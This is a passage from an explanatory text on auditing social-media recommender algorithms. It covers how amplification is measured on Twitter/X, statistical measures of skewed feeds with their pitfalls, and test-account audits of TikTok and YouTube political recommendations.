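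The researchers also found no significant link between an individual politician's party and that politician's amplification. This can be compatible with the main result because the formula counts people, and someone who sees tweets from two members of a party counts only once for the party. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 100 people in the chronological feed and 200 in the personalised one (after correcting for group size). Each politician then has an amplification of 100%. Party X's politicians have separate chronological audiences, so the party reaches 200 people in that feed, while party Y's politicians both reach the same 100. If each party reaches 300 different people in the personalised feed, X has an amplification of 50% and Y of 200%. Huszár and colleagues show that overlap can produce such a discrepancy, but not that it explains the one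 they found. Very active politicians with large audiences can also dominate a party's total.

These figures are historical because they describe a feed that Twitter ran before Musk bought the company. They may also understate the effect, because the holdout group saw tweets shared by users with personalised feeds.

### Just before Twitter became X

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues tried to find out why right-leaning accounts gain from algorithmic ranking. They reused data from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), which contains the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 American users at the same moments in February 2023. About three-quarters of these users leaned left, so they matched all 188 right-leaning users with similar left-leaning ones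 and counted how many of the 376 had each account in each feed.

Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 people and the algorithmic feeds of 179. The algorithmic feed showed the Associated Press to 40 fewer people than the chronological feed did and the New York Times to 33 fewer, but it showed the right-leaning commentator Jack Posobiec to 32 more. Right-leaning accounts as a group did better than left-leaning ones.

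Whether the algorithm amplified the president's official account depends on how exposure is measured. The account appeared to 74 people in the chronological feed and 68 in the algorithmic one. But the algorithmic feeds drew on fewer accounts overall, with about 17,700 pairings of a participant and an account, compared with 31,900 in the chronological feeds. As a share of these pairings, the president's exposure was about two-thirds higher in the algorithmic feeds.

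The researchers ran a regression on 2,667 accounts to identify which traits went with gains and losses. Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted since buying Twitter gained an average of 1.5 more participants than otherwise similar accounts. Accounts that posted more conflict-stirring tweets also gained. Those that posted more about politics lost, as did officially verified businesses and government bodies. After accounting for these factors, leaning right made no difference, and the researchers conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained because of their behaviour and Musk's attention.

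Two of the study's results complicate this conclusion. Left-leaning accounts still lost exposure relative to neutral ones in the regression. Musk had also interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts and 28 left-leaning ones, when about 48 and 55 would have been expected if leaning made no difference. If the algorithm rewarded closeness to an owner who favoured one side, controlling for his attention removes part of the skew that critics complain about. The data are correlational, so Musk may also have replied to accounts because they were already prominent in his feed.

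### Averages can mislead about individual users

Auditors can learn little about any one person's feed from an average over accounts. Bouchaud and colleagues found that accounts that tweeted rarely were amplified most per tweet, but that feeds became more concentrated on a small share of accounts. The most active tenth of followed accounts wrote just over half of the tweets, while the tenth shown most often supplied over 70% of what participants saw.

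Users also differ from one another. Efstratiou and colleagues calculated how often left- and right-leaning accounts would appear if feeds matched the accounts each group of participants followed, and compared this with the algorithmic feed:

| Participants | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | −14% | +105% |
| Independents | −20% | +31% |
| Republicans | −28% | +13% |

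The figure for Democrats is so high partly because they followed few right-leaning accounts to begin with. An overall average would describe none of these groups well. When Morosini and colleagues audited X with AI agents, toxic posts were amplified by 39% on average, but by 80% for left-leaning personas, and they detected no amplification for right-leaning ones. Effects can also have opposite signs. In Bouchaud and colleagues' data, the algorithm reduced tweets from right-leaning accounts by 31% for left and centre-left users, but increased tweets from accounts further to the right by 88% for centre-right users, though there were only 33 centre-right users.

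### Why amplification shows neither intent nor harm

When Twitter published the 2021 results, it said it had established what was happening but not why, and that "all algorithms amplify". A ranker that predicts likes will promote a party whose supporters like more posts, even if nobody at the company intends to favor that party. The code Twitter released in 2023 contained labels for Democrats, Republicans and Musk's own tweets, but Efstratiou and colleagues think these were probably for testing and monitoring. An auditor who wants to prove intent needs evidence of what people at the company knew and decided.

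Amplification is also separate from harm. An algorithm can amplify harmless content, such as cat pictures, and it can reduce harmful content while still showing a lot of it. If a chronological feed would show a scam a million times and the algorithm shows it 800,000 times, amplification is −20%. For overtly harmful content, Lum and Lazovich therefore suggest counting exposure without a baseline. For disputes about who gets attention, they suggest measuring how unequally the platform distributes it, alongside how satisfied users are with what they see.

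### Should people stop using the word?

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani argued in 2022 that "amplification" is too ambiguous for legislation. Lawmakers had put the word into several bills without defining it, and people used it in at least three senses: more reach than under some alternative, any distribution at all, and showing users things they hadn't asked for. Daphne Keller's definition in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021) differs from these and covers any exposure beyond what a platform's basic hosting or transmission creates. Under that definition, YouTube amplifies a video whenever its recommendations bring in extra viewers, regardless of what another recommender would have done. Stray and colleagues preferred plain statements, such as that a post reached a certain percentage more people in one system than it would have in another.

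*Making Amplification Measurable* (2023), by the same three writers, argues for keeping the word "amplification" in research. It defines "relative algorithmic amplification" as the change in distribution under one algorithm compared with another, while user behaviour stays constant. It asks researchers to define the content and the baseline, count how often people see the content, separate the algorithm's effect from users' behaviour, and state the period. The last two are hard because users and publishers adapt to a new algorithm. In some experiments users took three to six months to adapt. When Facebook demoted sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers switched to sensational posts about crime. The Twitter holdout group had years to develop different habits, so behaviour wasn't constant. Comparing paired feeds from the same moment largely avoids this problem, but can't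 show what would happen if everyone switched algorithms.

Narayanan accepts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *An Introduction to My Project* that there is no neutral baseline for measuring amplification, because today's platforms could not exist in recognisable form without algorithms. He doesn't think this makes the term "amplification" useless, since privacy and fairness also lack agreed definitions.

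The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the plain statement that Stray and colleagues recommended in 2022 is an amplification ratio with its baseline stated. Researchers can reasonably keep the word "amplification" if they state the baseline, and ideally they would also report a second one so that readers can check whether the result switches between amplification and reduction. If a statute used the word without naming a baseline, a judge would have to choose one, and in a case like that of the strike posts, that choice would decide the verdict.

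## Statistical measures of skewed recommendations

After choosing a baseline, an auditor still has to express the difference between two feeds or rankings as a number. Several measures can do this, and they can give different results on the same data. The number also needs a realistic margin of error, which is harder to calculate for a personalised feed than it may seem.

### Shares, odds and positions

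Suppose videos about one party take up a share p₁ of one feed and p₂ of another. The simplest measure is the difference, p₁ − p₂, in percentage points. An auditor can also divide one share by the other, as amplification ratios do, or compute an odds ratio. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

| Shares in the two feeds | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
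| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 30% and 24% | 6 points | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 1.13 | 2.25 |

As with amplification, the difference and the ratio can give very different impressions of rare content. The odds ratio works equally well whether the auditor counts the party's videos or everything else, because doubling the odds of seeing one halves the odds of seeing the other. However, readers mistake it for a ratio of shares. This is harmless for rare content, but in the bottom row the odds ratio is 2.25 even though the content became only an eighth more common.

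Morosini and colleagues used a ratio for their overall results on X and a difference for their day-by-day comparisons, because many chronological feeds had no toxic posts on a given day. KInIT, a research institute in Bratislava, also uses a difference in *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026). To measure how closely TikTok matches ads to a user's interests, KInIT takes the share of the user's ads that match those interests and subtracts the share of ads on the same topic among users of the same age with other interests.

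All these measures count the top place in a list the same as the tenth. Position-weighted exposure gives more weight to higher places, commonly with w(r) = 1 / log₂(r + 1) for rank r. The first five weights are 1, 0.63, 0.5, 0.43 and 0.39. A group's exposure is its items' share of the total weight. If a shop puts its own two products at the top of a list of five, they get 55% of the exposure. At the bottom they would get 28%, although they fill 40% of the places either way.

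The weights reflect an assumption about how much attention each rank gets, and that assumption is poor for some products. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) uses weights that match the rates at which people click on each rank. TikTok fills the screen with one video and users swipe to see the next, so it makes little sense to weight the second video more than a third lower than the first.

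### Concentration among sources or sellers

When the complaint is that a few sources get all the attention, auditors often use the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Put n sources in order from least to most exposure, and let xⱼ be the exposure of the jth:

G = Σ (2j − n − 1) xⱼ / (n Σ xⱼ)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all sources appear equally often and close to 1 if one of very many sources gets every appearance. Four sellers with 1, 1, 2 and 6 appearances have a Gini of 0.40. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) studied four AI search engines answering Swiss shopping and property questions and found an average Gini of 0.715 for the cited websites. Google's AI Mode had the most concentrated citations, with a Gini of 0.782.

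A Gini coefficient stays the same if the largest and smallest sellers swap places, so it can't show whether a platform favours its own goods. It also depends heavily on which sellers are counted. Including six sellers that were never shown, along with the four above, raises the Gini from 0.40 to 0.76 without any change in what shoppers saw.

The highest possible Gini score also depends on the size of the catalogue. *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Rampisela et al., 2023) shows that if every user gets the same k items from a catalogue of n, the most unequal outcome possible, the Gini is 1 − k/n. With ten recommendations per user, the maximum is 0.5 for a catalogue of 20 items and 0.99 for a catalogue of 1,000. A difference in raw Gini scores between a small shop and a large one would therefore mostly reflect the sizes of their catalogues. A later thesis,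 *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), recommends rescaling such measures so that 0 is the fairest possible result and 1 is the most unfair.

### Overlap between lists

Sometimes the auditor only wants to know whether two users get different things. Jaccard similarity is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

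Two lists of ten that share six items have a Jaccard index of 6/14, or 0.43. The index is easy to misread. If the lists for two consecutive days are equally long, a value of 0.35 means that about half of each day's sources also appear on the other day's list. Schulte and colleagues, however, write that it means about 65% of sources change from one day to the next.

Jaccard takes no account of order. One remedy is Kendall's tau, which takes all pairs of items, subtracts the pairs that the two lists put in opposite order from those they put in the same order, and divides by the total. Another is rank-biased overlap (RBO), which puts more weight on the top. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) gives the formula:

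RBO = ((1 − p) / p) Σ A_d pᵈ

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is a weighted sum of A_d, the share of the top d items that two lists have in common, over every depth d. The auditor chooses the parameter p, between 0 and 1, which sets the weights. A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. If two very long lists are identical except that the top two items are swapped, RBO equals p, so the same swap gives 0.9 or 0.5 depending on the auditor's choice. Jaccard similarity gives 1 for these lists because it ignores order.

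Real lists are finite, so an auditor computing RBO has to decide how to handle the depths beyond the end of a list. Schulte and colleagues set p to 0.9 and stop the sum at the end of the shorter list. With that method, two identical lists of five sources would score only 0.41, and two identical lists of ten would score 0.65. They interpret their low RBO scores (0.21 to 0.26 from day to day, against Jaccard scores of 0.34 to 0.42) as a sign that the order of sources changes as well as the sources themselves, but some of the gap between the two measures comes from the cut-off.

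### Topic mixes

Two feeds can share no videos and still be much alike, for instance if both are half football. To compare their mixes of topics, auditors can use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let Pᵢ and Qᵢ be the shares of topic i in the two feeds, and Mᵢ the average of the two:

JSD = ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ / Mᵢ)

This measure is 0 when two feeds have the same mix of topics and 1 when they have no topic in common. Unlike a difference in one topic's share, it covers all topics at once. But it does not show the direction of a shift, and it treats all topics as equally far apart, so a shift from cookery to gardening counts the same as an equally large shift from cookery to self-harm.

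Divergence values are also hard to interpret. If one feed is 50% news, 30% sport and 20% music, and the other is 30% news, 50% sport and 20% music, the divergence is only 0.036. But two samples of 200 videos from the same feed, sorted into 20 equally common topics, will have an average divergence of about 0.034 by chance alone. An auditor who didn't know this could report a shift in topics where there was none.

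### The noise floor

Platforms give different results even to identical users, which complicates every measure here. Auditors deal with this by running duplicates, a practice that goes back to a search audit that Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues published in 2013 and extended in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017).

They paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users to run 80 searches through a proxy server. Whenever a user searched, the server sent the same query at the same moment from two fresh accounts. The rate at which the two fresh accounts disagreed with each other was the noise floor. Only disagreement beyond it counted as personalisation:

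personalisation = D(user, control) − D(control, second control)

By this measure, personalisation changed 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing.

To find causes, the team then built accounts that differed in one trait. The test of gender, for example, used a male account, a female account, one marked "other" and a second female account as a control. Of the traits tested, only being logged in and the location of the IP address changed results more than noise did. To reduce noise, all accounts searched at the same time and through the same data centre. They also waited 11 minutes between queries, because a search for "hawaii" would otherwise affect Google's results for the next search. Even so, identical browsers got almost the same results (a Jaccard index of 0.998) but in a somewhat different order (a Kendall's tau of 0.88).

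Feeds are much noisier. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of accounts that did the same things at the same time. They compared the hashtags of every video in one feed with those of every video in the other, and the average Jaccard similarity was about 0.10. Among all control accounts with the same set-up it ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, so a single pair gives a poor estimate of the noise floor. The feeds also grew less alike the longer the accounts watched.

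Comparing accounts with control twins can change an audit's conclusion. Earlier researchers had treated a fall in the popularity of recommended videos as a sign of personalisation, since a feed that learns a user's tastes should move towards niche material. Mosnar and colleagues had some accounts watch certain topics for longer, and the average play count in those accounts fell by 70% between the first and second halves of the session. It fell by 64% in the control accounts, which showed no such interest.

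On AI search engines, noise can account for nearly all of the apparent change in sources between days. Schulte and colleagues found that only about half the sources carried over from one day to the next, but the overlap was just as low when they repeated the same prompts within 24 hours, with Jaccard scores of 0.32 to 0.43.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a better way to create matching accounts. They recorded the signals that the TikTok app sent while an account watched videos, then replayed them from new accounts that had watched nothing, making each one a clone of the original. To check the clones, they fetched the next 200 recommendations for the original and four clones without signaling to TikTok that anyone had watched or skipped them. All five accounts got similar amounts of cooking videos, and far more than fresh accounts did. An auditor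 can then treat the clones differently, knowing that they started from the same history.

### Counting accounts rather than videos

Suppose an auditor runs two groups of ten accounts, and each account sees 200 items. In one group 30% of the items are of the kind in question, and in the other 24%. If all 4,000 items were independent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the difference) would be

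√(0.30 × 0.70 / 2,000 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 2,000) = 0.014

or 1.4 points. Dividing the difference of 6 points by this gives z ≈ 4.3. Auditors usually call a result significant when z is above about 2, and chance would produce 4.3 about twice in 100,000 tries.

But the items are not independent. If one account happens to linger on a political video in its first minute, its whole feed may tilt towards politics. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the fraction of the total variation that lies between accounts rather than within them. With m items per account, it inflates the variance by the design effect:

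design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the 2,000 items in each group carry as much information as about 183 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 10.95, which raises it to 4.6 points and lowers z to 1.3. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five.

With ten accounts per group, watching more videos barely reduces the standard error, which would not fall below 4.4 points however many videos each account watched. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points, the auditor would need about 47 accounts per group, each watching 200 videos.

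Ibrahim and Girmay show how treating repeated measurements as independent can produce a misleading result. They recorded the view counts of political TikTok videos every hour. When they treated each reading as a separate observation, the gap in reach between pro-Israeli and pro-Palestinian accounts had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶. When they used one value per account, the p-value was 0.81. Successive readings of the same video were almost perfectly correlated (ρ = 0.98), so the 173,050 readings carried as much information as about 960 videos, which came from a few dozen accounts.

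They then randomly shuffled the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. The hourly analysis still found a significant gap in 95% of the shuffles, while the account-level test found one in 4%, close to the intended 5%. Any auditor can run this check without estimating ρ.

Careful recent audits still treat items shown to the same account as independent. Kaplan and colleagues pooled 200 videos from each of two accounts per condition and tested them as 400 independent videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of recommendations for accounts that kept watching them and 16% for accounts that began skipping them, which gives a z of about 4.9. If ρ, the correlation between videos shown to the same account, were 0.01, z would fall to 2.8, and if ρ were 0.05, it would fall to 1.5. Two accounts are too few to estimate ρ well. But the team also ran its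 main experiment five times for each of three topics, with new accounts each time, and treating each run as a single observation would avoid the problem. The advertising audit that KInIT describes used eight accounts to cover two ages and four interests. With only one account for each combination, collecting more videos cannot separate the effect of age from differences between individual accounts.

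### Many tests at once

An auditor who runs 20 tests on an unbiased feed should expect one of them to be significant at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% × i/m, where i is its rank, and treats that result and all those before it as significant. Under standard assumptions, on average no more than 5% of the results it treats as significant will be false positives.

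Morosini and colleagues tested whether X responded to an account's apparent age, gender and location on six outcomes, which makes 18 tests. Two had p-values below 5%: accounts that appeared older got more toxic posts from the algorithm (p = 0.031), and accounts that appeared more urban got fewer polarising ones (p = 0.024). Neither result was significant after correction for multiple testing, which required the smaller p-value to be below 0.0028 or both to be below 0.0056.

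They then tested for effects within each of their 14 personas, which raised the number of tests to 252. About 13 of these would be significant by chance alone, and they found 26. Joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. So X probably responded to some of these signals for some personas, but the data can't show which of the 26 effects are real.

No statistical correction accounts for analyses that the auditor tried but did not report. Ibrahim and Girmay listed 24 defensible ways to analyse their data, and 19 of them gave a significant result, though not all in the same direction. They had chosen and registered their main analysis in advance, which is the best protection against choosing an analysis for its results.

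### Errors in the labels

Audits of thousands of videos rely on software to decide which ones are political, toxic or commercial. If the software catches a fraction Se of the true cases and correctly passes over a fraction Sp of the rest, then a true share p shows up as

q = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

With Se at 0.80 and Sp at 0.95, true shares of 30% and 24% appear as 27.5% and 23%. The difference shrinks from 6 points to 4.5, so an audit with equal error rates in both feeds understates it. The distortion is worse for rare content. A true share of 1% appears as 5.75%, and most of the flagged items are false positives. Auditors who know Se and Sp can solve the equation for the true share, p.

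The classifier that Kaplan and colleagues used missed about a fifth of cooking videos and wrongly flagged few other videos, so they reasonably treat their cooking figures as lower bounds. KInIT checks a sample by hand and improves its classifier if accuracy falls below a set level, such as 90%. But accuracy is a weak test when the content is rare. If 5% of videos are undisclosed ads, a classifier that flags nothing is 95% accurate.

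In the advertising audit, two people checked the software's labels for 113 videos and judged the type of ad correct in 90.3% and 88.5% of them. The errors were spread about evenly among the types, and KInIT concludes that they introduced no systematic bias. But the checkers had drawn similar numbers of videos of each type. In a feed where most videos are not ads, the software can mislabel more ordinary videos as ads than it misses real ads, even if its error rate on ordinary videos is low.

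Errors that differ between the two feeds are more dangerous, because they can show a difference where none exists. Auditors can guard against this by checking the labels separately for each group. Ibrahim and Girmay did this by language, and found that the software's label for a video matched the known position of its account 93.4% of the time in Arabic and 92.6% in English.

### Adjusting for popularity

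A platform accused of favouring one side often replies that people like that side's videos more. Auditors can test this by comparing equally popular videos, but adjusting for popularity can remove the effect they are looking for.

Suppose two videos are equally appealing, and one in ten viewers of each presses the like button. The recommender shows the first to 10,000 people and the second to 5,000, so they get 1,000 and 500 likes. An auditor who compares only videos with the same number of likes will find that they also had the same number of views and conclude that the recommender is neutral. Likes per view would be a better measure here, though the recommender influences that too by choosing who sees each video. Follower counts have a similar flaw, since earlier recommendations helped to build them.

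Whether to adjust for appeal depends on the complaint. Testing whether a platform holds back a party's videos compared with equally appealing ones requires some adjustment, ideally using a measure of appeal from before the recommender acted or from outside the platform. If the complaint is about what voters saw, the unadjusted figure is the relevant one. It is usually worth reporting both. The 2026 thesis advises measuring exposure and relevance separately, because it found that some scores combining them stayed near "perfectly fair" even for the most unfair rankings.

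### How large a difference matters

The four-fifths rule of US employment regulators is hard to apply to feeds because the result depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In the example with 30% and 24%, the ratio is exactly 0.80, which is the rule's threshold. If the auditor instead counts the items that are *not* of that kind, the shares are 70% and 76%, and the ratio is 0.92, well above the threshold. Employers and applicants agree that being hired is the outcome to count, but there is often no such agreement for a feed.

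A ratio also ignores severity and scale. One extra video per thousand is trivial if the video is about the weather, but serious if it explains a method of suicide. If 10 million people each watch 200 videos a day, that increase adds 2 million showings daily. Averages can also hide how exposure is spread across users. A mean of 2% could come from 2% for everyone, or from 20% for one user in ten and nothing for the rest, so for serious harms an auditor should also report how many accounts exceed a chosen threshold.

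The best substitute for a legal threshold is probably a margin that the auditor states and justifies before collecting data. The margin is the smallest difference that would matter, in units of what a user sees. The auditor then compares the whole confidence interval with the margin. If the margin is 3 points, the clustered example is inconclusive, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +15 points. If a very large audit found a difference of 0.5 points, give or take 0.2, the difference would be real but too small to matter.

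The same approach helps in interpreting null results. Ibrahim and Girmay report no evidence of "moderate-to-large" suppression. But their confidence interval for Israel and Palestine includes a gap that many people would call large, in which a randomly chosen pro-Israeli account gets more views per follower than a randomly chosen pro-Palestinian one about three times out of four.

Ideally, auditors would base margins on evidence of how much harm a given amount of exposure does, but for most complaints nobody has that evidence. They can instead compare a difference with how much the same measure varies from month to month, or how much it changes when a user switches to a chronological feed. They should give absolute figures alongside relative ones. In Morosini and colleagues' data, an older apparent age raised the number of extra toxic posts the algorithm showed by about 70%, or eight posts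 per thousand.

A regulator could also set the margins, and would have to choose different ones for election content, self-harm and shopping. This would settle disputes faster than letting each auditor choose, but platforms could then aim to stay just below the published limit.

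## Audits with test accounts

Test accounts let an auditor control what each account watches and whom it follows, which isn't possible when studying real people's feeds. The auditor can make two accounts behave identically except in one respect. If their feeds then differ by more than noise, that difference in behavior is the likely cause. But each decision about how the accounts behave can also affect the result, and audits of the same platform have reached opposite conclusions.

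### An audit of TikTok, step by step

Before the 2024 US election, a team at New York University Abu Dhabi tested whether TikTok treated Democrats and Republicans alike. The team published the results in Nature as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026). Many details below come from an earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), and from the team's blog post, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*.

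From 30 April 2024, the team set up 21 TikTok accounts a week on Samsung phones that it reset to factory settings each time. Nine accounts posed as Democrats and nine as Republicans, with three of each in each of New York, Texas and Georgia. Three more in Georgia had no political leaning. The team faked each phone's GPS position and routed its traffic through a server in the matching state. It ran those servers itself because TikTok might have recognised a commercial service's IP addresses.

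Next, the accounts need a history, which auditors build in a stage called training, seeding or conditioning. On its first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos that favoured its party. The team took these videos from 54 channels and matched the two parties' channels on followers and likes, so that neither group trained on more popular material. The history doesn't have to be partisan. *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) used about 200 accounts during the same election to simulate different levels of interest in news and politics.

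The auditor then fixes how the accounts behave while collecting recommendations. In the Abu Dhabi audit, each account watched ten videos from the For You feed regardless of their content, paused for an hour, and repeated this for six days, up to 1,200 videos.

Only 323 of the 567 runs met the team's standard. TikTok shut down some accounts as bots, and others lost their internet connection, including the Texas accounts for part of July and August. To keep the comparison fair, the team paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, cut both to the length of the shorter one, and dropped pairs with fewer than 150 videos each. These steps can't correct for bias if TikTok's bot detector catches some kinds of account more often than others.

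The 323 runs produced 284,093 recommendations. The team used three language models to label the videos from their transcripts. The models voted on whether each video was political and, if so, which party it supported or attacked. TikTok supplied English transcripts for only 26.2% of the recommendations, but the team found no significant difference in partisan mix between these videos and a large sample without transcripts.

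Finally, the auditor compares the groups. The team scored each account from −1 to +1 by taking the share of its political videos that helped Republicans, by praising them or attacking Democrats, and subtracting the share that helped Democrats. One group's score means little alone, because a Republican account that gets Republican videos may just be getting more of what it watched. If Republican accounts average +0.6 and Democratic accounts average −0.6, TikTok is treating the two sides symmetrically. If Democratic accounts average −0.4 instead, TikTok is giving Republican accounts more of their own side's material than it gives Democratic accounts of theirs.

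### What TikTok recommended

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. The gap in own-side content appeared in all three states. Ibrahim and colleagues tested it by comparing accounts instead of individual videos, which avoids the clustering error. Both groups' feeds became more partisan over the 27 weeks, with a larger increase for Republican accounts.

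Both percentages appear to be percentage points. According to the team's blog post, Democratic accounts saw attacks on Democrats 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw attacks on Republicans 5.8% of the time. The relative difference between those rates would be far larger than 7.5%.

Most of the opposing content shown to Democratic accounts attacked Democrats rather than promoting Republicans. It was concentrated in videos about immigration, crime and foreign policy, while the opposing content shown to Republican accounts was mainly about abortion. OECD's *TikTok Algorithm Systematically Favored Republican Content During 2024 US Elections* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, misses the distinction between attacking Democrats and promoting Republicans when it describes the material as "pro-Republican content". The headline of Dolan's news report, *TikTok disproportionately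 served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (2026), is more accurate.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the skew arose because Republican videos were more popular. They built 48 models of how large the skew would be if TikTok had picked videos at random but favored those with more likes, comments, shares or followers. The observed skew was well above the prediction of every model. They also calculated that engagement outsiders can't see could explain the skew only if Republican and Democratic videos differed on it 98 times as much as they differ in likes. That may not be a large difference if the gap in likes is tiny.

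A more basic weakness of these tests is that public counts add up the reactions of everyone who saw a video, while a recommender predicts the reaction of one particular viewer. Public counts would not reveal, for example, that an attack on Kamala Harris with few likes overall still kept Democrats watching to the end. The team found that Republican videos with more comments from Democrats did not go more often to Democratic accounts, but people who comment are a small and unusual part of an audience.

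Two features of the design could also have contributed to the skew. The team found that its Republican training channels were more often independent creators, while the Democratic ones were more often officeholders. If TikTok has many more videos in the style of independent creators, it could easily recommend more of the same to Republican accounts, however it treats the parties. The test accounts also watched every recommended video, whereas a real Democrat might swipe away from an attack on Harris and then be shown fewer. Republican accounts watched everything too, so this can't create an imbalance by itself, but it could let an early one persist.

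The team lists further limits in its blog post. Transcripts miss messages conveyed through images, tone of voice or other languages. Accounts used for only a week show only how TikTok treats new users. The team also can't tell whether the skew came from a deliberate decision, from the recommender's response to the available videos, or from both. It surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were significantly more likely to report seeing content that favoured their side. This fits the audit's results, though people's impressions of their feeds are weak evidence of what the feeds contained.

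The audit is strong evidence that new accounts with these histories got unequal feeds in 2024. It is much weaker evidence about the cause.

### 100,000 accounts on YouTube

One possible response to the doubts left by an audit with 323 usable runs is to use more accounts. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), the largest attempt, used 100,000 test accounts. These were browsers that YouTube could recognise by their cookies, since registering that many real accounts would have required phone verification for each. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it describes YouTube as it was before August 2022, when the paper was submitted.

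Each browser watched 100 videos for 30 seconds apiece, all from one of five positions between very left and very right. To place a video on this scale, the researchers looked at who had tweeted about it. They counted how many well-known left-wing figures (L) and right-wing figures (R) those people followed on Twitter:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the people who tweeted about a video followed 30 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones, the video's slant is +0.5. The scale measures the politics of the people who share a video, so a left-wing video shared mostly by angry conservatives will count as right-wing.

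After training, the homepages largely matched the accounts' politics. The first recommendation was very left for 58.0% of very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of very-right ones. Across the eight recommendations visible without scrolling, these shares fell to 33.6% and 48.0%. For accounts trained on centrist videos, the first recommendation was right or very right 44.4% of the time and centrist 30.1%.

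The researchers also tested for rabbit holes, in which a feed concentrates more and more on one kind of content. Each browser started from a random training video and accepted the next recommendation 20 times in a row. For very-right accounts, the share of very-right videos was 70% above its starting level at the first step, but only 37% above it after 20 steps. The average slant of the very-right videos they watched rose only from +0.77 to +0.79.

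The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of accounts received at least one such recommendation. The lists include QAnon and white-identity channels, but also channels labeled "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", so it is debatable how much of this increase is worrying. The share fell after the tenth step, probably because the lists covered fewer of the channels recommended at later steps.

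Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 accounts to audit YouTube's recommender and concluded that it had a right-wing bias. The same year, the Abu Dhabi team published an audit that found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's political recommendations in the United States. The first result is unlikely to be due to chance with so many accounts, but the audit's design could still have affected it, because every account shared that design.

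### How the design affects the result

Researchers who audit YouTube also disagree about whether its recommendations lead viewers towards mainstream videos or towards obscure and extreme ones. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) tests whether the auditors' methods could explain such contradictions.

The researchers trained browsers on 32 videos, either obscure or popular, about topics such as the flat earth. Each browser then opened an obscure or popular seed video and followed recommendations for ten steps, while the researchers recorded at least 40 suggestions at each stop. They ran identical browsers at the same time to measure noise.

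Changing the seed video shifted the average views of recommended videos by 1.5 or 2.9 million beyond the noise, depending on the training. Replacing all 32 training videos shifted it by 0.8 or 1.8 million, depending on the seed. So the most recent video can matter more than a long history, and an auditor who starts every account from the same news clip may mostly measure that clip's effect. Choosing many seeds at random, as Haroon and colleagues did, averages out this effect. The seed also influenced the topics of the recommended videos more than the training did, but this was likely because the two seeds differed in topic and the two training sets did not.

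The number of recommendations followed in a row mattered even more. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth. The variety of channels also fell, from the equivalent of about 24 equally common channels to about nine. An auditor who looks only at the first page of suggestions will therefore see more popular videos from a wider range of channels than one who follows ten suggestions in a row, and both sets of findings can be accurate.

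Chandio and colleagues also tested some shortcuts and found no significant difference between logged-in accounts and browsers with cookies, or between watching all of a training video and watching a tenth of it. These tests may have missed real differences, because most compared only about four runs with four others, and some of the margins of error spanned several million views. The result on watching time may not apply to TikTok, where Kaplan and colleagues found that accounts that skipped cooking videos were shown about half as many of them as accounts that kept watching.

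On X, auditors also have to choose how many accounts to follow and how far to scroll. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, studied both choices with a simulation. They collected tweets from accounts that 6,363 real French Twitter users followed. They produced two feeds for each user, one in reverse-chronological order and one ranked by the predicted chance that the user would like or repost each tweet. They trained the prediction model on the recorded behaviour of volunteers.

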